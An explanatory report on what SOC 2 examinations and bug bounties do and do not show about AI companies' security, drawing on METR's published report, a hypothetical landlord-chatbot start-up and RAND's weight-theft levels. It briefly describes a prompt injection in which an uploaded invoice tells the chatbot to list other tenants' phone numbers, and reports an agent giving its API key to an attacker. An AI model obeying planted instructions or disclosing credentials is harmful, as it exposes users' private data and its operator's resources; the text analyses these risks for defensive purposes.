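# SOC 2 reports and bug bounties as outside checks on the security of AI companies

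## What do a SOC 2 report and a bug bounty each claim to show?

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company that handles other people's data protects its systems. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find security flaws in a company's products and report them privately. Both practices come from the ordinary software business, and AI companies now point to both when asked whether their systems are secure. They rest on different kinds of evidence, and neither is a finding that a company is secure.

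### Why outsiders depend on someone else's check

A hospital that wants to send patient letters through a chatbot cannot inspect the developer's access logs itself. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full description of a company's defences would also help an intruder. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more would not settle whether a company is secure. They write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer does give outsiders more access, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

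Ordinary customers get a little access by contract. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, which governs business customers' data, a customer may audit the company's controls at its own expense, with a scope and date that both sides accept. The customer normally has to wait if a similar audit took place in the past twelve months. It is easier to ask for the SOC 2 report, which Anthropic supplies on written request. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) allows one inspection a year, to the extent that data protection law requires it, again at the customer's expense and with minimal disruption. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead. Both clauses cover the data that customers send in, and neither gives customers a right to inspect how the company protects the model itself from theft.

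Regulators may have legal powers that customers lack, but they still need people who can interpret what they find, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on governments alone for that expertise. Business partners are mostly in the same position as customers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rents its servers from Amazon Web Services without touring the data centres. Its managers read Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year, according to METR's own *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, which METR's partners can read in turn.

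### What there is to protect

An AI company may hold any of the following:

- **Customer data:** prompts, uploaded files, and any records that the model can look up while it answers.
- **Model weights:** the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can run it without the developer's filters.
- **Research secrets:** training methods, unpublished results, plans. METR treats even the existence of a partner's unreleased model as sensitive.
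- **Training and test systems:** the computers on which staff build models and try them out. Someone who tampers with these can alter a model before any customer sees it.
- **The behaviour of the deployed model:** a chatbot that obeys an attacker's instructions can give away data even when staff have configured every server correctly.

A SOC 2 report is meant to reassure companies that outsource work that the supplier is protecting their information, as Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits, which would cover misuse and unintended behaviour as well as theft, and would include models that a developer runs only internally.

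How much each item matters depends on the company. Every item applies to a developer of large models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that builds on other people's models may have no model weights of its own. Lovable, which sells a tool for building apps, routes its requests among models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service. It has to protect its customers' data and its own software, but it depends on its suppliers for the security of the models. METR, an evaluator, has about thirty staff and doesn't sell a chatbot, yet it holds secrets that belong to the developers whose models it tests.

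### An opinion on controls

A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a failure. At METR, for example, staff review every quarter who has access to which systems, and remove a departing employee's access within three days.

The AICPA publishes a list of outcomes, the trust services criteria, under the headings of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and each company's management decides which controls will achieve them. One security criterion is that a company withdraws people's login credentials once they are no longer authorised. METR's controls for this include its quarterly review and a checklist for departures. Another company could meet the same criterion with software that closes accounts automatically.

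The accountant's part is an attestation: an independent opinion on a statement that someone else has made. METR's managers first asserted in writing that their description of the system was accurate and their controls suitable. The auditor, Insight Assurance, examined the evidence and concluded that "in all material respects" the controls were "suitably designed" to provide "reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its security commitments. Each of those phrases is a limit. The opinion also depended on two conditions, that METR's controls operated effectively and that Amazon applied the controls which METR's design takes for granted. (This was a Type 1 report, on the design of controls at one date; a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.)

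A certificate declares that a company has met a set standard, and Pawlicki was blunt that SOC 2 "is not a certification". She still put its level of assurance on a par with that of a financial audit, and a licensed accountant has to sign the opinion. She objected to the badge because an examination can cover any combination of the five headings. METR's covers security alone, while OpenAI tells business users of ChatGPT that its auditor looked at security, confidentiality, privacy and availability. The same badge on both websites would hide that difference.

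Some companies still call SOC 2 a certification. OpenAI promises "SOC 2 Type II certification audits" in its *Services Agreement Security Measures* (2024). When Lovable announced its SOC 2 report in August 2025, it included the report among its "certifications", alongside ISO 27001, an international security standard that does lead to a certificate. The makers of the coding tool Cursor are more careful, and their *Security* page lists the ISO certifications separately from a "SOC 2 Type II attestation".

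The loose use of "certified" is older than SOC 2. Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, traces it to SAS 70, a 1992 standard for controls that could affect customers' financial statements. By the late 2000s suppliers were advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a security standard. The distinction matters because a buyer who thinks of the report as a certificate asks only whether the supplier has one, while a buyer who knows it is an opinion has a reason to ask what the accountant examined. Zeltser points out that the supplier decides what the accountant examines and also hires the accountant. The buyer still bears the risk. According to another article in the Journal of Accountancy, a report is useful for assessing that risk but "does not relieve the user entity of responsibility for risk".

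### A search for counterexamples

Bounty hunters look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a security property of a system, such as the property that one customer cannot read another's files. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe a dispute over whether flaws in AI models count as vulnerabilities. One view is that they are special because attacks on them exploit rules that the model inferred from data and that no programmer wrote. The other view is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data exploits a vulnerability whether the target is a database or a language model. The second view gives a cleaner definition, but it excludes much of what people dislike about chatbots, such as false answers.

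A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules on which systems outsiders may test and how to report the flaws they find. It often includes some protection from legal action. If the company also pays for reports, the policy is a bug bounty. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, has an unpaid policy. It accepts reports of flaws in its AI tools, but not general observations about how a model behaves without a specific security impact. Other organisations offer little more than an email address. Piao and colleagues looked for any channel for reporting flaws at 264 AI companies and found none at 96 of them. The companies that explained how they handle AI flaws were typically model developers, while makers of AI apps typically had a policy that did not mention AI flaws.

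An auditor begins with the company's list of controls and checks whether each one exists and, in a Type 2 examination, whether it worked. A bounty hunter tests the running system and needs to find only one way in. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains the logic behind this difference. A break-in proves that a system can suffer a bad outcome, but no observation can prove that it never will, because the break-in may not have happened yet. An auditor can observe whether a system meets every goal on a list. The customer, however, wants to know whether meeting those goals guarantees that a system will never suffer a bad outcome, and a single system that met them all and was still broken into shows that it doesn't.

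A valid bounty report at an audited company comes close to being such a refutation, but it shows only that a bad outcome can happen, not that one will. Herley also draws this distinction. Knowing that a bad outcome can happen is usually enough for a company to decide what to fix.

Herley's argument also implies that no observation can show that a control on an auditor's list is unnecessary, since that would take a system known to be secure without it. He had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove whether a stronger one was necessary. Experience can therefore justify adding controls to the list but never removing them. Logic alone also can't show that companies with all the controls suffer fewer break-ins than companies without them, which would take data on break-ins.

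A bounty that turns up no serious flaws is also hard to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how many people looked. Suppose a serious flaw exists and each person who looks has a 1% chance of finding it (the figures here are invented). If ten people look, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If five hundred look, it falls to about 0.7%. A year without reports is therefore almost no evidence that such a flaw is absent in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second, but an outsider who knows only that nothing was reported can't tell which case applies. The calculation also overstates the larger group's chance of finding the flaw, because it assumes the searches are independent. Five hundred people running the same scanning tool may be no more likely to find it than a handful working independently.

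### Both checks at one small company

Pellworth, a hypothetical start-up, sells landlords a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs and leases by looking up their records. The company downloaded a large model whose weights are public, fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on old support messages, and runs it on rented cloud servers. Pellworth has a SOC 2 report on its live service and a bug bounty for its website and chatbot.

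| Part of Pellworth | SOC 2 examination | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts and laptops | Looks at who has access and how Pellworth removes it | Sees almost nothing from outside |
| Website code | Looks at whether a second engineer approves changes | Looks for flaws in the result |
| Chatbot's answers | Looks only at controls that Pellworth has listed | Accepts leaks of data, rejects wrong or rude answers |
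| Cloud host's data centres | Leaves them to the host's own auditor | Forbids testing, since they belong to someone else |
| Fine-tuning workspace and stored weights | Leaves them outside the boundary | Does not list them as targets |

If an engineer leaves Pellworth and nobody closes her account, an auditor who compares the list of leavers with the list of live accounts has a fair chance of noticing. A bounty hunter could not see the open account without stealing her password. But if a tenant can get a neighbour's lease by changing one digit in a web address, a bounty hunter might find the flaw in an afternoon. The auditor could miss it, because Pellworth's records may show that a second engineer approved the code, as the control requires, and the auditor has no duty to read the code for mistakes.

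The chatbot creates a similar problem. A tenant could upload a repair invoice that includes an instruction to list every other tenant's phone number, and the chatbot could list them. This is called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads. Pellworth's bounty would pay for a report of this attack because it exposes private data. Its SOC 2 report could still be clean if management never listed a control against prompt injection and the auditor accepted the other controls as sufficient.

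The last row of the table, the fine-tuning workspace, should worry Pellworth's customers most. Neither check covers it, though it holds the adapted weights and a copy of the old support messages, which include tenants' names. Pellworth broke no rule by leaving the workspace out of both. METR's real report similarly covers the platform on which it runs its evaluations but not its developers' sandboxes or its non-production accounts.

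## How is a SOC 2 examination done, and what does the report say?

Pellworth could leave out its fine-tuning workspace because a company's management decides what its SOC 2 examination covers. Management also chooses the categories, writes the system description and lists the controls. The auditor gives an opinion on what management has written.

SOC 2 dates from 2011. According to Agency, a compliance company, the AICPA created it because suppliers were using SAS 70 for a purpose it didn't suit, and a separate report, SOC 1, took over financial reporting, SAS 70's proper subject. The criteria are older. *Suitable Trust Services Criteria and Illustrations* (2003), by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CICA, already covered nearly the same five categories.

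### Choosing the categories

Management first decides which system the auditor will examine, and under which categories. The definitions come from the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020):

- Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
- Availability means that customers can reach and use the system as the company has promised. The AICPA sets no minimum level of performance.
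- Processing integrity means that the system does its work completely, accurately, on time and with proper authorisation.
- Confidentiality means protecting whatever the company has designated as confidential, until the company disposes of it. Trade secrets count, so model weights could too, if they sit inside the system under examination.
- Privacy applies only to personal information, and covers how the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and deletes it.

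The security criteria apply whichever categories management picks, because they also serve as the "common criteria" for the other four. In *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts 61 criteria, 33 of them under security. Availability adds three to those 33, and privacy adds eighteen. The 33 security criteria fall into nine groups, listed here with one control that METR put under each.

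| Group | Subject | Criteria | One of METR's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment | 5 | Background checks on new employees |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 | A channel through which users can report failures |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 | A formal risk assessment at least once a year |
| CC4 | Monitoring | 2 | A yearly self-assessment of controls |
| CC5 | Control activities | 3 | A yearly review of security policies |
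| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 | Encryption of stored customer data |
| CC7 | System operations | 5 | A yearly test of the incident response plan |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 | Approval of changes before they go live |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation | 2 | Cybersecurity insurance |

The first five groups contain 17 criteria, slightly more than half of the total. The AICPA took them from a general framework for internal control published by COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies, and they would suit a manufacturer as well as an AI company. Most of what people think of as computer security is in CC6, CC7 and CC8.

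The criteria are looser than they look, because many of them include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". According to the AICPA, the objectives in a SOC 2 examination are the commitments the company has made to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. The criterion on physical access, for example, requires the company to restrict entry to its facilities well enough to keep those commitments. A company that promises little can therefore do less and still meet the criteria, and two companies can meet the same criterion with very different levels of protection.

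Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which describe what a good control might look like. In the 2020 text, the criterion on login credentials has three: the owner of a system authorises new credentials, someone removes credentials that are no longer needed, and someone reviews the whole list from time to time. These are not requirements. The AICPA states that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Management may adapt a point to its circumstances or consider something else instead. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the test is whether the company's controls materially meet the criterion itself.

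The points of focus still influence companies and auditors. In 2022 the AICPA revised the points and related guidance but not the criteria, yet EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned companies that they might have to change their controls. Fitzgerald adds that auditors use the points to shape their tests. An auditor will probably ask a company about any point it ignores, but the company can still get a clean opinion if it has a good answer.

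In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft would cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and address AI through points of focus. If the AICPA adopts it, it will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027, so the 2017 criteria govern any report a buyer can read today.

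### The description and the assertion

Management next writes the system description, which tells readers what the auditor examined. The description must follow a second set of standards, the AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025). According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), there are nine criteria, including two that were new at the time. One requires the company to disclose its principal commitments to customers, and the other requires it to disclose system incidents. The AICPA is seeking comments on an update to these criteria, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

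Almost every AI company depends on suppliers, which the description can handle in two ways. The inclusive method makes the supplier's controls part of the examination, while the carve-out method leaves them out and lists only what the company assumes the supplier does. Management chooses the method, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

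Managers then sign their assertion about the description and the design of the controls. For a Type 2 report, they also state that the controls worked throughout the period. The AICPA calls SOC 2 an "assertion-based examination" in its guide for auditors, *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*. The signed assertion makes management responsible if the description turns out to be false.

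### Tests, exceptions and the opinion

The auditor first identifies where the description or the controls are most likely to be wrong, and plans the work around those areas. At Pellworth, a checklist that a busy office manager fills in by hand would deserve more attention than a setting that the software enforces on everyone.

Auditors commonly test a control in four ways: asking staff how it works, watching them do it, inspecting the records it leaves, and repeating the procedure to compare results. Asking staff is the weakest test. If Pellworth's control is to close employees' accounts within three days of their departure, the auditor will want the departure dates from the personnel records and the closure dates from the login system.

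For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks only that a control exists and would do its job if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether people did follow it. The AICPA requires a Type 2 report to describe the auditor's tests in detail and give the result of each, and a Type 1 report contains neither. The contents page of *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026), from the materials-engineering company QuesTek, lists a last section on criteria, controls and "tests of controls". METR's Type 1 report has the same four sections, but its contents page leaves out "tests of controls".

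Type 2 periods vary in length. QuesTek's ran for twelve months, the one in Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) for six, and the one in Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) for three. In three months, a quarterly access review may happen only once, which is little evidence, and a yearly test of the incident plan may not happen at all. According to Schellman, an audit firm, the AICPA's guide explains how auditors should assess and present controls that did not operate during the period. Readers have to look for these entries in the report, because "Type 2" on a website doesn't show them.

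When a test finds that a control did not work as described, the auditor records an exception. The auditor can still give a favorable opinion despite one exception. Suppose Pellworth took three weeks to close a former employee's account, but the quarterly review would have caught it and the login records show that nobody used it. The auditor could reasonably conclude that Pellworth still met the criterion, and the exception would appear only in the table of tests near the back of the report.

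The opinion takes one of four forms. An unqualified opinion, usually called a clean one, means the auditor found the description fair and the controls adequate in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same with a stated exception. For example, if Pellworth had no working process for closing accounts, the auditor might approve everything except the criterion on credentials. An adverse opinion means the problems were serious and widespread, so the reader should not rely on the controls. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because the company could not or would not supply enough evidence. All four come in a document titled "SOC 2 report", so a supplier that "has a SOC 2 report" could in principle have an adverse one.

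### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely check every case. Suppose Pellworth makes several hundred code changes a year, its control requires a second engineer to approve each, and 5% in fact go live without approval. The auditor draws 25 changes at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all 25 are in order is 0.95^25, or about 28%. More than a quarter of the time, the auditor would see no failure in a control that fails one time in twenty. With 60 changes the chance drops to 0.95^60, about 5%. (This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is small compared with the total.)

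The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how often a control might fail when a sample shows no failures. A control that fails 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 25 draws without a failure. A clean sample of 25 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the control fails less than about 11% of the time. Sixty clean draws lower that limit to about 5%.

A more careful company might have a control that fails only 1% of the time. It would get through 25 draws without a failure 78% of the time, against 28% for Pellworth. A clean result is thus less than three times as likely from the careful company, so it is only modest evidence that a company is careful. The careful company would also show at least one exception 22% of the time, so a buyer who rejects every supplier with an exception will turn away some good ones and still accept a fair number of companies like Pellworth.

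Larger samples don't help with controls that seldom run. If Pellworth skipped one of its four quarterly access reviews, an auditor who looks at two of the four will miss the skipped one half the time. Larger samples also don't help when the list the auditor samples from is incomplete. If engineers push emergency fixes through a separate route that leaves no entry in the change log, even a large sample from the log won't include those fixes. A careful auditor therefore checks where the list came from before sampling from it.

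### METR's report from front to back

METR's report is unusually useful because anyone can read it. In the first section, the auditor, Insight Assurance, gives its opinion that the description fairly presents the system as of 1 August 2025 and that the controls were suitably designed on that date. The opinion is unqualified, subject to the conditions about METR's and Amazon's controls.

In the accountants' standards, "reasonable assurance" means a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty, with no percentage attached. The auditor sought reasonable assurance that METR's controls were suitably designed, and suitable design means that the controls would themselves give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its commitments. The auditor's reasons for not claiming certainty are that people make mistakes, people get around controls, and a design that is adequate today may become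 inadequate when conditions change.

The second section is management's one-page assertion. It repeats the auditor's two conclusions in nearly the same words, adding the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge and belief". Management and the auditor both dated their statements 16 December 2025.

In the third section, METR describes its Production Inspect Action Platform, which its staff use to test AI models. The platform includes the machines that run the tests, the databases that hold the results, a viewer for reading them, and a program called Middleman that relays requests to the models. The examination also covers the tools that deploy new code, store passwords and send alerts. METR set its own six security commitments, and the auditor judged its controls against them. They cover access, intrusion detection, scans and penetration tests, incident handling, encryption, and the retention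 and disposal of data.

METR used the carve-out method for Amazon Web Services. The auditor states that the examination did not cover Amazon's services or evaluate its controls. The description lists only two assumptions about Amazon, that it guards its data centres and that it destroys old hardware properly, although METR also relies on Amazon for computing, storage, databases, permissions and logs. Someone who wants to know how well Amazon runs those services needs Amazon's own report.

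METR also had to disclose what changed after the examination date. It reported no significant incidents, but said that Inspect Action had replaced an older platform, Vivaria, as the main service its staff used. The role of the system under examination had therefore changed in the four and a half months between the examination date and the signature.

### Two criteria and their controls

The last and longest section goes through all 33 security criteria. METR lists its own controls under every one except physical access, which it leaves to Amazon. This is a Type 1 report, so it has no test results.

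Criterion CC6.2 covers issuing and withdrawing login credentials, and requires a company to register and authorise users before it issues any. METR lists five controls for this criterion: the quarterly review, the departures checklist, a policy on adding, changing and removing users, a rule that access depends on a person's job, and a rule about how people log in.

That last rule is loosely worded. It requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys". MFA is a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and an SSH key is a file that identifies the user's computer. Because of the "and/or", a system that asked only for a username and password would arguably comply. METR appears to be much stricter in practice. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), by February 2026 its central login system accepted only FIDO2, a standard for hardware keys and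 passkeys that is hard to defeat by phishing. Another company could list the same control but rely on passwords, and be far easier to break into.

The written control for the departures checklist has a similar weakness. METR's description gives a three-day limit for removing a leaver's access, but the table of controls mentions only agreed time limits, without saying what they are.

Under criterion CC7.1, a company should be able to detect configuration changes that introduce new vulnerabilities, and to detect when it is exposed to newly discovered ones. METR lists six controls for this criterion, and only one directly searches for vulnerabilities. In that control, software continuously scans METR's systems, and staff track critical and high-rated findings until they have fixed them. The other five are consistent configuration, approval of changes, logging, written policies and the yearly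 risk assessment.

METR lists the scanning control, in the same words, under eight of the 33 criteria, including those on risk assessment and change management. Reusing a control is legitimate, since one control can serve several purposes, but it means that a long table can describe fewer safeguards than its length suggests, and that a failure of the scanner would cause METR problems under all eight criteria.

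METR's commitments include penetration tests, in which a company hires experts to attack its systems, but they don't appear in any of the controls in the last section. The report therefore doesn't show whether METR had carried out a penetration test by August 2025. A partner who cared about this would have to ask for the tester's report separately.

The distinction matters because scanners are best at finding flaws that someone has already catalogued. METR's scans look for common security issues and known flaws in open-source components. In May 2026, a bug that METR itself had introduced came to light in a public page for reading transcripts of AI tests. It could have let an outsider reach unpublished data, including some from sensitive models. METR (2026) learned of the bug from an independent researcher, took the page's query service offline and paid a bounty. It believes that nobody exploited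 the bug. The platform that the auditor examined also included a web viewer, but METR does not explain whether that viewer shared any code with the public page.

### After the examination date

As of 31 August 2026, METR still cited only its Type 1 report, which it described as a "SOC 2 Type I certification", although the AICPA objects to the word "certification". Its partners therefore had an auditor's opinion on the design of its controls, but no published opinion on whether the controls worked.

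One failure in the meantime fell outside the boundary. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app the researcher had built largely with AI. A bug silently switched off the app's login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets a program use a paid model, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything beyond that key, which worked only on public models.

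A Type 2 report might not have helped much here. The auditor would have had no reason to look at a personal server. METR's listed controls include a monitoring tool that sends alerts when activity crosses preset thresholds, but METR had no spending limit on the stolen key and, at the time, no way to set one. An auditor could have tested every threshold that existed, seen each alert arrive on time, and recorded no exception. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines.

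These limits partly explain why the report has a restricted-use clause. METR's auditor addressed the report to METR's management, current and prospective users and business partners of the platform, the accountants who serve them, and regulators. These readers are expected to understand the service, the criteria, the risks and Amazon's role. Someone without that background could easily mistake an opinion on one platform for an opinion on the whole organisation. METR put the report on its website anyway, which helps outsiders, although the auditor did not write it for them.

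Most companies release the full report only to customers and prospective customers, often under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report is written for the general public. It contains an opinion on whether the controls worked but, as the AICPA specifies, no detailed description of the tests and their results, so its readers don't see the table where exceptions would appear.

Even a reader authorised to see a SOC 2 report learns only about the past. METR's auditor signed its report 137 days after the examination date. Automation Consultants' examination period ended on 1 October 2025, and its report is dated 10 December, 70 days later. The AICPA lets a company display the SOC logo for twelve months from the date of the report, according to a notice that Automation Consultants reprints. The company could therefore show the logo until December 2026, more than fourteen months after the last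 day the auditor's opinion covers.

Suppliers often cover the time since the report period ended with a letter in which management states that nothing important has changed. Buyers tend to accept these letters, which is probably sensible for a gap of a few weeks, but no auditor has tested management's statement.

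## What does a clean SOC 2 report leave unexamined at an AI company?

A clean SOC 2 report means an auditor found the controls adequate for one system, as management described it, and for the promises the company had made about that system. Pellworth's report did not cover the workspace where the company adapted its model. At a company that trains large models from scratch, the equivalent workspace may hold the company's most valuable assets.

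### Which systems are inside the boundary

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. It sends users of its consumer plans, Claude Free, Pro and Max, to a separate page. A Claude Pro subscriber therefore can't assume that the SOC 2 reports cover their account.

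Anthropic's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a form for the Texas state programme that vets cloud services, is slightly more specific, stating that Claude for Enterprise runs in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". In software, "production" means the live systems that customers use, as opposed to the systems where staff develop and experiment.

A developer has to protect more than its live systems. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists five environments in which model weights need protection: training, research, internal use by the developer's own staff, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. "Production environment" most naturally means the servers that answer customers, and a reader can't tell from the phrase whether it also includes any of the other environments.

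Anthropic's boundary probably still includes some weights, because a production system that hosts Claude needs at least one copy to run it. That doesn't show whether the boundary also includes copies on research clusters, or unreleased models that no customer uses. Those copies matter because a thief needs only one. RAND points out that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

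OpenAI's public description for business users of ChatGPT lists the four categories its auditor examined, but these categories don't identify which machines the audit covered. Neither company's description makes clear whether research clusters and weight stores are in scope.

A customer with access to the full report can check whether the system description includes the systems on which the company trains models and stores weights, including the weights of unreleased models. METR answered the equivalent question publicly by naming its exclusions, so confidentiality doesn't always prevent a company from saying what is covered.

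### Promises made to customers only

Moving the boundary would not be enough by itself, because the auditor judges the controls against the company's commitments to its customers, and an AI company's commitments are mostly about its customers' data.

If thieves copy a model's weights and touch nothing else, customers' prompts and files are still safe, so the company may have kept every promise it made to its customers. The people most likely to be harmed are those the thieves use the model against, and they have no contract with the company.

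The developer has its own reason to protect the weights, because it would lose something valuable if they were stolen, but its loss may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for producing about 750 words with a stolen model (both figures date from 2024). A thief pays only the second cost. RAND similarly argues that if security plans are left entirely to the developer, one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

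A company could voluntarily narrow this gap by designating its weights as confidential, including the confidentiality category in its SOC 2 examination, and promising customers that it will protect the weights from theft. The auditor could then examine the controls that support that promise. But the promise might not specify which attackers it covers, and controls that would stop a dishonest contractor might not delay an intelligence service at all.

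### Suppliers and their suppliers

When management carves a supplier out of the examination, a buyer of ordinary software can usually fill the gap by asking for the cloud host's own report. AI products often have more layers of suppliers. To follow a prompt all the way, a Lovable customer would need reports from Lovable, the model developer that handled the request, and the cloud company whose servers ran the model. Each report could carve out the next company in the chain, so all of them could be clean even if nobody had examined how the companies' systems work together.

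Suppliers that help a developer but don't run its product pose a different problem. In April 2026, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, through a supplier's environment. Such access harms a developer less than having the model's weights copied, because the developer can cut it off once it notices, but who could use the model still depended on the supplier's security.

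Anthropic's public descriptions of its SOC 2 coverage don't mention suppliers' environments, so we can't conclude from the incident that its auditor missed anything. The SOC 2 rules would allow the audit to include or exclude those environments. A supplier counts as a subservice organisation if the company depends on the supplier's controls to keep its commitments to customers. A contractor with early access to a new model may not qualify, since no customer is using the model yet.

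Such a contractor should still come up elsewhere in the examination. According to Baker Tilly, SOC 2 includes criteria on assessing and managing risks from third parties. But a company can meet them by reviewing its suppliers, and a review may consist of reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report. *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), by the compliance consultancy Tevora, recommends asking which suppliers have privileged access and which of them use further suppliers. Under RAND's stricter standard, a developer that expects attacks by capable criminals should have a supply chain whose security matches its own.

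### Criteria written before chatbots

None of the 2017 criteria mentions model weights, training data, prompt injection or model behaviour. According to Baker Tilly, the AICPA has not formally incorporated any of the main AI-specific frameworks, including ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the European Union's AI Act.

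An auditor can still examine AI controls, because the criteria describe outcomes and leave the methods open. In Baker Tilly's examples, a company could include AI-specific threats in its regular risk assessment, log who uses its training data, and write an incident procedure for a compromised model. For the processing integrity category, it could train only on approved datasets, test each model for accuracy and bias before release, and record every retraining.

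None of these is compulsory, so the reader has to check the table of controls to find out which ones a company has listed.

Of the SOC 2 categories, processing integrity comes closest to covering whether a model does its job properly. It is also the one category missing from the list OpenAI publishes for business users of ChatGPT. The omission is understandable, because the category suits a payroll system much better than a chatbot. An auditor can independently work out the one right answer to a payroll calculation, but many questions to a chatbot have no single right answer, and the same question can produce different replies.

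Sampling also works badly for testing how a model holds up under attack. Suppose a model fails on one malicious prompt in a thousand (an invented rate). An auditor who tries 25 such prompts at random has a 0.999^25 chance of seeing no failure, or about 98%. An attacker who tries a thousand has a 1 − 0.999^1000 chance of at least one success, or about 63%. The auditor's sample fairly measures how the model usually behaves, but an attacker needs only one failure. The calculation also understates the attacker's chances, because real attackers learn from their failures and don't choose prompts at random.

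The AICPA's proposed criteria would address some of this. In *The future of SOC reporting*, a page announcing a training session for companies, KPMG expects criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, with new or expanded considerations for AI. KPMG planned for the session to cover data quality, reliability, bias, explainability and security, as well as whether auditors know enough about AI.

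The draft puts its AI material in the points of focus, though. If those stay optional, the change will be better than not mentioning AI at all, but it won't require a developer to protect its weights or test its model against prompt injection.

Two other AICPA projects from October 2026 are easy to confuse with this one. One is a guide for auditors on financial statement audits in which the company or the auditor uses AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). It doesn't change SOC 2.

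The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have launched an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents. The AICPA's most direct response to AI is therefore an addition to SOC 2 that an ordinary SOC 2 report doesn't include.

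AIUC sells both certification and insurance for AI agents, according to an announcement by Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company with an AIUC-1 certificate. If AIUC insures the agents it certifies, it has a reason to be strict, because it loses money when they fail. But it also earns money from certifying them, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

Accountants have a commercial interest in this kind of work. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published a paper in 2025 on the lack of trust in AI. NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025) reports that the paper also identified opportunities for accountants to lead such engagements. Accountants may well be right that buyers need an independent opinion. But Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let anyone check whether their proprietary software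 is reliable and secure, and auditors can't apply any criteria without that access.

### Theft by a state

SOC 2 criteria don't specify an attacker, whereas RAND based its security levels on attackers. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security staff and employees of leading AI companies, and collected 38 ways of stealing model weights. It then sorted possible thieves into five groups by their resources and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop the corresponding group, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

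| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One measure that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
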